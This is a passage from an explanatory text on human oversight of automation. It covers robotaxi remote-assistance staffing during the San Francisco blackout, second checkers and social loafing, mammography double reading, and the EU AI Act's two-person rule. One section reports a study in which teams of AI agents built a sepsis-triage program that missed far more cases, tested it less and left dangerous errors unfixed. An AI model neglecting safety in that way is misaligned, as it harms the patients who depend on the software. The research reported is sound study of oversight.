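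Only three people used each aid, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the wait times in seconds do not apply to other work. Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits only with four drones and put them into the formula, which is a weaker test than counting how many drones a person can handle. The relative size of the waits is more informative. The operators lost far more time to problems they had not noticed than to queues, which designers tend to worry about.

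### From one operator to a pool

Large fleets usually pool their operators instead of assigning each one a fixed set of vehicles. When a vehicle is in difficulty, it sends a request, and the next free operator answers it. This keeps one operator from having three vehicles in trouble while a colleague has none. The designer then has to work out whether the pool can answer requests as fast as they arrive.

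In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo reported having roughly 3,000 vehicles and a pool of 70 agents. If each vehicle sent one request an hour and each request took an agent 30 seconds (both invented numbers), the fleet's 3,000 hourly requests would create 25 hours of work. On average, 25 agents would be busy and 45 would be free.

If the vehicles run into trouble independently of one another, the agents in the pool will hardly ever all be busy at once. The number of busy agents will stay between about 15 and 35 about 95% of the time, so a manager might reasonably conclude that the pool is too large.

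If something affects the whole fleet and each vehicle sends four requests an hour, 12,000 requests come in every hour and the work rises to 100 agent-hours. The 70 agents can answer only 8,400 requests in that time, so the queue at first grows by 3,600 an hour, or one every second.

At this rate, 70 agents can keep 2,100 vehicles moving. The queue levels off when the other 900 are standing still, because a vehicle waiting for an answer sends no new requests. By then, a vehicle that requests help waits more than six minutes instead of 30 seconds. Delays get worse if the stationary vehicles block others, which then request help too.

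The tipping point in this example is 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour. Below that rate the service appears to run well, but slightly above it hundreds of vehicles stop. If the bad hour happens once in an otherwise normal day, demand still averages only about 28 agents over 24 hours, or 40% of the pool. Average load is therefore a poor guide to staffing whenever a single cause can make many systems need help at once.

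### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first detailed account of the day, a car may also send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

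The confirmation check is an approval, like the air traffic controller's acceptance of a computed route, and the car waits until an agent answers. The answer normally comes quickly, but Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even occasional requests added up to a great many.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable difficulty with them. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm requests from the cars rose far above their usual level, and agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or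 call them back.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's emergency services, describes three incidents that affected the fire department. At 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Shortly after 5:30 pm, another car blocked a fire department unit on its way to an active fire on Grant Avenue. The first incident came well before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot explain all three.

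Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times through a hotline for first responders. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, told reporters that he eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

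Waymo later told the city that the surge in requests for remote assistance had also delayed answers on the hotline, which should have been a way around the backlog. According to the SFMTA, dispatchers had also had trouble with the hotline earlier, on 8 June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

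The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension still left stationary cars in the road. The city warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

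### Did 1,500 cars stall?

Accounts of the blackout disagree about how many cars stopped. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stoppages. Waymo's filing gives 1,593 stoppages among 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so some cars must have stopped more than once. A Waymo spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, a similar number of vehicles.

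A stoppage here means a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says that its total also includes stops in ordinary traffic and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remainder, 63 by SFCTA's count, someone had to retrieve the car. Both figures count a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one, although only the longer stop is likely to hold up an ambulance for long.

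Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's lawyer, citing trade secrets, declined to give the number of stalled vehicles at a hearing of the state regulator in early January. The company disclosed the totals three weeks later. It still treats the duration and location of stoppages as confidential, though the city says it needs both to plan for emergencies.

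### What went wrong and what Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that it did not look like a software failure in the cars. The software did contribute by sending so many requests, but each car behaved cautiously and more or less as its designers intended. The trouble came from hundreds of cars depending on the same group of people.

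Too few agents may have been only part of the problem. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to how companies sort and assign requests when there are more than they can handle. Smith was speculating about Waymo from what he had seen in the wider industry, but the mechanism is plausible. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an agent first answers the car at the back of such a line, that car still cannot move. The agent would have to see the whole line and start at the front.

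On 2 March 2026 a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo. The company apologised, and its incident-response manager said it took "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". Its representatives said they had not stopped the service at once because they wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would return had been too optimistic. They declined to say how long cars had obstructed traffic, how many operators Waymo has per car in service, or when it would have more capacity.

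Waymo has made several changes since the blackout:

- An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.
- Staff can mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations.
- Hotline staff receive more training.
- A triage system sets priorities among operational problems.

Marking the region is probably the most important change, because it reduces the number of requests. In the invented example, cutting requests from four to two per vehicle per hour would clear the queue without adding agents. Waymo's director of product management told the committee that cars at dark lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

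This also removes a human check when the streets are most disorderly. Whether the junctions become more dangerous depends on how often an agent's answer used to prevent a mistake. If the answer was nearly always "go ahead", the check delayed ambulances for little benefit. Waymo does not disclose the share of requests in which a person's input changes the car's plan, so nobody outside the company can judge.

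Olsen and Goodrich point out that triage based on a poor measure of urgency can be worse than checking each robot in turn. If a system ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list however often the operator looks at it. A robotaxi that needs a tow truck could take up an agent's time in the same way.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called the hearing, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and have a much larger workforce available in an emergency. That would help with surges that no software update covers, such as one caused by an earthquake, provided the extra people are trained and can start within minutes. In the invented example, more than 500 cars would be stopped after 15 minutes, before most people could drive in to work.

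### How robotaxi companies staff remote assistance

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but the ratio is only a rough guide to how many vehicles each agent handles, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging and no agent is assigned a set of 43.

Waymo says its agents respond to requests from a car's software and do not continuously monitor a vehicle or group of vehicles. The software can use or reject an agent's advice. An exchange usually lasts seconds, after which the agent is available for another request.

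More detail came out because Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies in February 2026 with questions about their remote staff. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that the company's driverless trucks should remain safe even if nobody answers their requests, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo's letter describes two levels of staff. Ordinary agents need a certificate for each type of request they handle, from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The more senior Event Response Team deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. About half of all agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, but the response team is entirely in the United States.

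These levels make the pool smaller than it looks, because the 70 agents include the response team and a request can go only to someone with the right certificate. A blackout that produces thousands of simple confirmations and dozens of blocked fire engines puts pressure on both groups. An ordinary agent with time to spare cannot take over a call from the fire brigade. Specialised staff probably give better answers, but specialisation reduces the flexibility that makes a pool efficient.

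When people answer requests instead of monitoring, the likely failures also change. In the drone experiment, the longest waits came from problems the operator had not noticed. Waymo relies on the car's software to detect when the car needs help, which spares people a dull job they would do badly. This approach works less well if the software fails to detect a problem. People can also give bad advice, as when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an agent answered incorrectly.

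According to Waymo's letter, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies, so "advice" is an accurate word for most of what the agents do. But when cars requested checks at dark traffic lights on the evening of the blackout, they waited for a reply, and the lack of one was enough to keep a car in the middle of a junction.

Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and, as a last resort, may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. Amazon's Zoox says that its remote staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only on request. Zoox also tracks their workload in real time. If it gets too high, the company brings in more staff, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

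A company can adjust span during the day by reducing its fleet. In the invented example, if a company took 900 of its 3,000 vehicles out of service as soon as requests quadrupled, 70 agents could just keep up with the rest. But the vehicles have to get off the road first, so the company must act while they can still move. Waymo's suspension came almost an hour after requests surged. Zoox has not published evidence of how well its arrangement works under a comparable shock.

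### Latency and the missing numbers

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, emphasizes latency, the delay in sending information between a vehicle and a remote agent.

| Company | One-way delay reported, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Aurora | None given |
| May Mobility | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent; 80 from agent to vehicle |
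| Nuro | 200 |
| Tesla | None given |
| Waymo | 150 for US centres; 250 for centres abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 |

The senator's office considers this spread a serious risk and notes that no federal standard sets a limit. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but most of these companies do not allow remote driving. Their vehicles brake and steer themselves while they wait for advice. Latency still matters because old information could mislead an agent about a cyclist or a closing gap, but a quarter of a second is very short compared with the minutes that cars spent waiting in San Francisco.

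The senator's letter requested the average and worst-case time from when a vehicle generates a request until a person begins to deal with it, which would include any time in a queue, but the published figures mostly cover transmission alone. Waymo did add that the whole process, from request to answer, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. An average over millions of miles can be accurate without showing how long requests took on an evening like 20 December.

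All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since so many resolve themselves. May Mobility said that figures from different companies would not be comparable. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but these percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

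The companies are right that comparing request rates can mislead, since a cautious car that often asks for confirmation may be safer than one that seldom does. But judging whether a pool is large enough still requires the request rate, the time each request takes and the number of trained people on duty. A city could learn more from the longest wait in the fleet's busiest hour than from any of the latency figures, and a company could publish that figure without revealing how its software works.

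## When a second person checks the same decision

A bigger pool of remote agents can answer more requests, but each answer still comes from one person, who may be wrong. An organisation can guard against such errors through human redundancy, giving the same check to more than one person. Safety experts recommend it for nuclear power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, and European breast cancer screening uses it routinely. A second checker roughly doubles the labour cost of a check, so it matters how many more errors two people catch than one.

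### The arithmetic of a second checker

The idea comes from engineering. If a pump fails one time in ten, and a backup pump fails just as often but independently, both fail together one time in a hundred. For two people to work like two pumps, three premises have to hold:

- Each person checks as carefully as they would alone.
- One person's miss does not make the other's miss more likely.
- When either person catches an error, somebody acts on it.

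Suppose a person working alone misses 20% of a system's wrong outputs. If all three premises hold, two people will both miss only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2).

In practice, two controllers looking at the same cluttered display may well overlook the same alert. A correlation expresses how far their misses go together. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both people always miss the same errors. If each person misses a share m of the errors and the correlation is r, the share that both miss is

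m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%. The second person still helps, but stops only half as many extra errors as they would if the two checks were independent.

Sharing the work may also make each person less careful. If each person's miss rate rises to 45%, two independent checkers will both miss about 20% of errors (0.45 × 0.45), and the organisation pays two people for the result it used to get from one. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, a rise to 31% is enough to cancel the gain from adding a second checker.

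The benefit of a second check depends on how often the team acts on an objection that only one person raises. If each person independently misses 20% of errors, both catch 64%, both miss 4%, and only one person catches the remaining 32%. If the team accepts that person's objection only half the time, another 16% of the errors get through, for a total of 20%. This is the same share that one person working alone would miss, and the result holds for any miss rate the two people share.

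A second checker also adds false alarms. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs and either can block an output, the two together reject almost 10%.

### Effort falls when people share a check

Social loafing, the drop in effort when people share a task, is well established for simple group work. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested whether it also affects people who oversee automation. In the study, 36 people, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and watched an automated system diagnose the state of 144 reaction chambers, one after another. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure.

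The experimenters told each participant in one group that they alone were responsible for these checks. They told each participant in the other group that the checks were shared with the person at the next workstation, and that only the pair's joint result would count. Partitions hid the neighbour's screen, and partners could not talk.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people who thought they were sharing the task with a partner checked 85. Pairs covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked. If two people had worked independently and each checked 112, they would have covered about 137, because each would have skipped 22% of the diagnoses and both would have skipped the same one only 5% of the time.

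The shortfall seems to come almost entirely from lower effort. Two people who each make 85 checks independently should cover about 120 diagnoses between them, and the pairs covered slightly more. A result close to that estimate makes sense because the partitions kept partners from influencing each other.

The difference between 112 and 125 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 36 people. Pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked and individuals left 32, and a larger study might have confirmed that 40% reduction. The trend over time is more worrying, because pairs clearly did better only at the start. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as they gained practice, while people sharing the task checked slightly less, and most of the advantage disappeared.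 The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they said they felt, so a manager who asked them would probably not have discovered the problem.

People can loaf without being lazy. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose members each decide how much effort to put into monitoring. Each member would rather make less effort, but everyone suffers if an error gets past the whole team. When another person joins, an error is less likely to get past everyone, so each member has less reason to make an effort and misses a larger share of errors. Adding people makes the team safer only if the benefit of slacking further shrinks quickly enough that everyone relaxes only a little.

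In a simple case of the model, halving one's miss rate always takes the same amount of extra effort. Adding members then neither raises nor lowers the share of errors the team misses. If one person would miss 20%, two people check less carefully until each misses about 45%, and three until each misses 58%. People do not calculate like this, but the model explains why a conscientious person might check less after hearing that a colleague is checking too.

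Larger teams are more exposed to this effect. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied security forces at nuclear sites, in which each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but beyond that size reliability falls, eventually below that of a single operator.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested individual feedback as a remedy in two further experiments, in which the automation sometimes failed. Some people worked alone, some shared the monitoring and expected only the team's result to count, and some shared it but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. People who shared the monitoring without expecting individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined result was no better than one person's. When people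 expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as those working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

This result is encouraging because the remedy takes few resources. Control room staff could record who checked which output and later tell each person how many errors they had caught and missed. Identifying the misses is difficult when real faults are rare, unless someone plants faults.

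### Checking after someone else

In many organisations, the second checker receives the work with the first checker's verdict attached. Cymek and Manzey studied this in 2022 by having two people, one after the other, check the quality of chemical products. According to the summary in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later study from the same university, the second checkers noticed that the first checker rarely made mistakes. They checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

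The 2023 study replaced the first checker with a robot arm. The 42 participants, all students, searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects such as scratches and faulty soldering. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record where they looked and for how long. One group worked alone. The other group believed that the robot had inspected every board first, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. In fact, the robot only imitated the movements of an inspection. Every defect was marked for the first three-quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter were left unmarked.

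People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet both groups searched about the same area for about the same time, and both said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that people in the robot group were "looking but not seeing" because they kept up the physical routine but paid less attention.

This complicates the use of individual feedback as a remedy. A log of how many boards each person searched would have shown nothing wrong, and feedback based on it might have rewarded people for searching without paying attention. Feedback on how many defects each person found would have revealed the difference.

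The result is fragile because it is based on five defects per person, and the difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which considers only the direction the researchers had predicted. The cause is also uncertain. People in the robot group may have loafed or shown automation bias. They had also gone about an hour without finding a defect that the robot had left unmarked, while people working alone kept finding defects throughout.

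The robot's marks covered all but five of the 96 defects, and the people who checked after it missed fewer than two of those five. People working alone missed about a fifth of all defects. So a person who checks less attentively behind a reliable machine can still make the combination safer, though by less than a designer would expect from how that person performs when working alone.

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, found no loafing among people closer to the trade. Non-destructive testing means searching a component for hidden flaws without damaging it, for example with ultrasound. The 84 trainees, trainers and researchers who took part evaluated images from real inspections. Those who believed somebody would repeat their inspection worked as hard as those who believed they were the only inspector. In a second experiment, Bertović led checkers to believe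 that a more experienced colleague had inspected the images before them. She expected them to make less effort, but they performed better. She attributes the results partly to the limits of her method, so they do not refute the other experiments, but they suggest that loafing depends on the people, the task and what the second checker believes about the first.

### Crews that watch the same instruments

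Partners in real crews talk to each other and look at the same displays. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 2000 that compared such crews with individuals. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. The 144 students flew simulated flights, in 48 two-person crews or alone, with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

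Crews and individuals did equally badly. Across all conditions, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If individuals missed about 31% of the unannounced events, two people working independently should both have missed about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. A difference that large would have been hard to overlook with 48 crews and 48 individuals.

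The experiment cannot show which premise failed. The co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems while monitoring, and only the pilot could press the buttons. If the co-pilot noticed a wrong instruction, they had to speak up and the pilot had to agree. Since Skitka and her colleagues counted only the crew's final responses, one person may have noticed some of the errors that got through. The Sepsis Watch nurses who kept quiet when a physician was unconcerned had a similar problem, since their job was to speak up as well as to notice.

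In the same study, one group was told it must verify every recommendation, and half of the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Participants who learned in training how people over-rely on automation followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 after normal training), but they missed just as many unannounced events as the others.

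These experiments don't establish how much loafing to expect in a control room. Most of the participants were students who had just learned the task and did not risk losing a licence or harming a patient. The sessions with the plant lasted 48 minutes and those with the circuit boards about 90, while colleagues on a shift may work together for years, during which they could come to rely on each other too much or learn each other's weak points. Faults in a real control room may be months apart. It is not clear that loafing would be weaker at work, because people in a laboratory assume that someone is watching them. The experiments make it credible that sharing a check can reduce effort, but the size of the reduction will have to be measured in the workplace.

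### One reader or two in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening provides better evidence about experienced professionals. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this practice or to a procedure in which software selected which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they read the images before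 turning on the marks. They had instructions to call back women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that radiologists detected 338 cancers with the new procedure and 262 with standard double reading. The number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Every woman received at least one reading, and additional readings fell from about 56,800 to 8,200. False alarms did not increase significantly.

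A test that finds more cancers may be finding harmless ones, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI-supported procedure detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI-supported procedure was not substantially worse than double reading.

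The trial removed most second readings and also gave the remaining readers a risk score and marks, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from each change. Nor does it show that second readers are useless. A radiologist using software still has a second check. The software's performance does not drop when it shares a task, and it may miss different cancers from those that people miss. The radiologists also knew that nobody else would read most of the images, which may have kept their effort high, although the trial did not measure this.

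Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading by humans detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The control group's radiologists found 5.0 per 1,000, so a second reader adds roughly a tenth. Combining these figures, which come from different programmes, suggests that a single reader would detect about 67% of cancers. If two readers' misses were independent, together they should detect 89%, well above the 73.8% in the trial. The gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between their misses.

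Much of this correlation probably comes from the images. Lång and colleagues report that only about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, and adding readers does not help find a cancer that is not visible. The working method may also contribute, because in both groups the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. An initial "no suspicion" may therefore have influenced the second opinion.

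In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the checkers worked more independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read the images without seeing the software's results. Any examination the software scored above a set risk level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. Two radiologists plus the software did better than the usual two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in the same trial, one radiologist plus the software detected at least about as many cancers as the usual pair. Both results favour adding a different kind of checker over another of the same kind.

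A second checker has advantages in screening that are missing in fast-paced work. A mammogram does not change, so a second radiologist can read it later, and the two can meet to settle a doubtful case. Cancer registries eventually show many of the cancers that readers missed, so a programme can measure what its second readers contribute. An air traffic controller with a minute to judge a computed route has no time for a consensus meeting, and a bad route that causes no incident may never be discovered.

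A control centre could still use this method of selecting cases and send only its riskiest routes to a second controller, such as those that pass close to a sector boundary in bad weather. This would work only if the risk score picked out the routes that the first controller was likely to get wrong. The Swedish software's risk score had better support, because earlier studies had found 87–90% of screen-detected cancers among the examinations with a score of 10.

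### A safety lead in teams of AI agents

Responsibility can also diffuse when every team member is software. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight others. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program could not both catch nearly every case and stay within the budget, so the agents had to choose a balance. With the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two.

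The agents in these teams divided the work, so each was responsible for one part of the program. They tested the complete program less often than a single agent did and were less likely to try to fix the dangerous errors they found. Reviewing each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent with authority to change any part of the program.

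Software agents do not get bored or resent a colleague, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model, so these results are weak evidence of how people behave. In a second task, building a news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. The study is still a useful comparison for human teams because it separates reviewing from ownership. A second reviewer can approve every part without anyone checking whether the whole is safe, which resembles the gap between the technician and the compliance officer in the hiring case.

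### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a second human check for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which typically means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), as reproduced by the European Commission, the organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

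The reason for the second check is that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned, according to Recital 73, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The recital adds that the two people checking may come from the same organisation, and that one may be the person operating the system.

The rule's main strength is that an error caught by one person gets stopped. A match needs two confirmations, so either person can block it without having to persuade a colleague or a superior, as the co-pilot in Skitka's experiment had to. The drawback is that the pair will reject more correct matches. If each person independently rejects 10% of them, together they reject 19%. That trade-off is probably good for a system that might lead police to the wrong person, but less so in a search for a missing child.

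The rule does less to keep the two people's misses independent. "Separately" implies that each person must make their own comparison, but the article does not require the second person to do so before learning what the first one decided. Both may also see the system's proposed match and its confidence score before they look at the faces. Even if they work in different rooms, the same wrong match could fool them both. A system that searches a large database returns the people who look most like the person in the picture, so its mistakes will often be lookalikes. A deployer could hide the first verdict until the second person has recorded theirs, so that one checker has less influence on the other. It could also mix the proposed match with other similar faces, so that neither person knows which one the system chose.

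Whether each person checks as carefully as they would alone depends on how the deployer organises the work. Article 12 of the Act requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified a result, so individual contributions will be traceable. But logging names doesn't give checkers the individual feedback that restored effort in Cymek's experiments. If the system is nearly always right and nobody tells the checkers about a mistake, each may come to rely on the other to catch errors.

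The law also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the areas where a wrong match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. An authority that uses the exemption relies on one person's judgement of a match proposed by a machine, the weak arrangement the rule was meant to replace. The argument for the exemption is that a border officer with a queue of travellers may not have a second qualified person at hand, and a hurried second confirmation could add delay with little extra safety.

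## Shared working artifacts: strips, boards, logs and voice channels

People also catch each other's errors without a formal second check, as long as they can see or hear the work as it happens. In many control rooms they do this through shared artifacts, which are physical or digital objects that several people read and change, such as flight strips, status boards and incident logs. Voice channels serve a similar purpose for people in different rooms, but there is no record of what was said unless someone makes one.

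Researchers often study these tools through distributed cognition, an approach from cognitive science that treats a team and its tools as one unit that remembers, calculates and decides. They trace information as it passes from a display into speech, handwriting or someone's memory. Hollan and Hutchins argue that a component belongs to the unit because of what it contributes to the task, wherever it is located. A designer who replaces a familiar tool may therefore remove part of the team's memory.

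### Landing speeds in an airliner cockpit

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins applies this idea to a routine task. An airliner's wing suits fast flight, so before landing the crew extends slats and flaps, panels at the front and back of the wing that provide more lift at low speed. Each setting has a minimum safe speed. Much below that speed, the wing may stall and the aircraft will drop. Extending the panels at too high a speed puts a heavy load on them. So the crew has to match settings to speeds fairly precisely, and the right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight.

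On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, one pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the aircraft's systems and the checklists. They prepare the speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they have little else to do:

1. The second pilot reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel panel, for example 121,600 pounds.
2. The second pilot opens a booklet of speed cards at the one for 122,000 pounds. It gives a minimum of 227 knots with slats and flaps in, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees is 128.
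3. The second pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The flying pilot repeats them.
4. Each pilot slides four markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of their own airspeed dial to these four speeds.
5. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the aircraft slows and the needle approaches the marker at 227. The flying pilot calls for the slats, and the second pilot checks the speed and moves the lever.
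6. On the final approach, both pilots compare their markers with the other dial and with the card, and confirm aloud that they match.

By the fifth step, the pilots only have to see that the needle is near a marker and know which setting the marker stands for, so neither has to remember the number 227. A separate orange marker shows the target speed for the final approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points to any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. The engineers chose that width for other reasons, and pilots discovered this use themselves.

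Hutchins argues that the markers replace a memory task with a judgement of whether two things are close together. In his account, remembering becomes a property of the whole cockpit, and the pilot's own memory doesn't improve. Designers can use this idea without deciding whether a cockpit literally remembers anything.

The speeds are now on the card, on two dials and perhaps in both pilots' memories, so a slip in one place will probably show up as a mismatch. But all these copies depend on a single weight. If the second pilot picks the wrong card, both dials will show the same wrong speeds. Either pilot may notice the mistake because the card also states the weight and normally sits a few inches below the fuel panel, where the two weights can be compared. If the panel itself is wrong, these comparisons won't reveal the error.

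Hutchins, who is also a pilot, had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, but he based this simplified account on an airline's manual. The account explains how the arrangement can catch errors but does not measure how many it catches. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that his description of the cockpit is incomplete.

### What controllers do with flight strips

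The longest of the control-room studies, reported in Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?*, began because France's research centre for air traffic control wanted to help controllers move from paper strips to computers. Mackay and her colleagues followed one team at the Athis-Mons centre near Paris for four months, including nights and weekends. They took detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work, filmed almost half of it, and showed the controllers edited clips to test the researchers' interpretations. They also visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands, for between a few hours and two days each.

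A printer produces a strip a few minutes before the aircraft arrives, and a controller puts it in a holder and places it on a board with the others. One strip in the study was for an Air France flight from Bordeaux to Paris, cleared to fly at 31,000 feet. The controller had added a downward arrow and the new level, 25,000 feet, and underlined the number once the pilot agreed, making it the legal record of the agreement.

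Mackay found that controllers also put the strips of two conflicting flights side by side, or push a strip partly out of its column as a reminder. When one position splits into two, whoever picks up a strip becomes responsible for that aircraft, and everyone nearby can see it happen. Controllers who take over a position usually touch every strip and move some of them. Mackay concluded that rearranging the strips matters more than their final layout because it makes the controller register each flight.

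The strips also let colleagues signal urgency without speaking. A planning controller prepares incoming traffic for the radar controller, who talks to the pilots. The planning controller keeps a new flight's strip out of the radar controller's sight if the flight can wait, moves it to the edge of the radar controller's view if the flight needs attention soon, and puts it on top of the board if the flight is urgent. The radar controller can still finish a thought before looking at the strip.

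All this is evidence about how controllers work, and Mackay acknowledges that the safety benefits are largely unmeasured. American controllers gave a similar account of the strips in *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?* by Durso, Batsakes and colleagues. Experts recorded about 220 hours of work at five centres, and the controllers there believed that their markings helped them remember and communicate. Their belief is plausible, but it does not show that they would make more errors without the markings.

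### Overhearing and listening in

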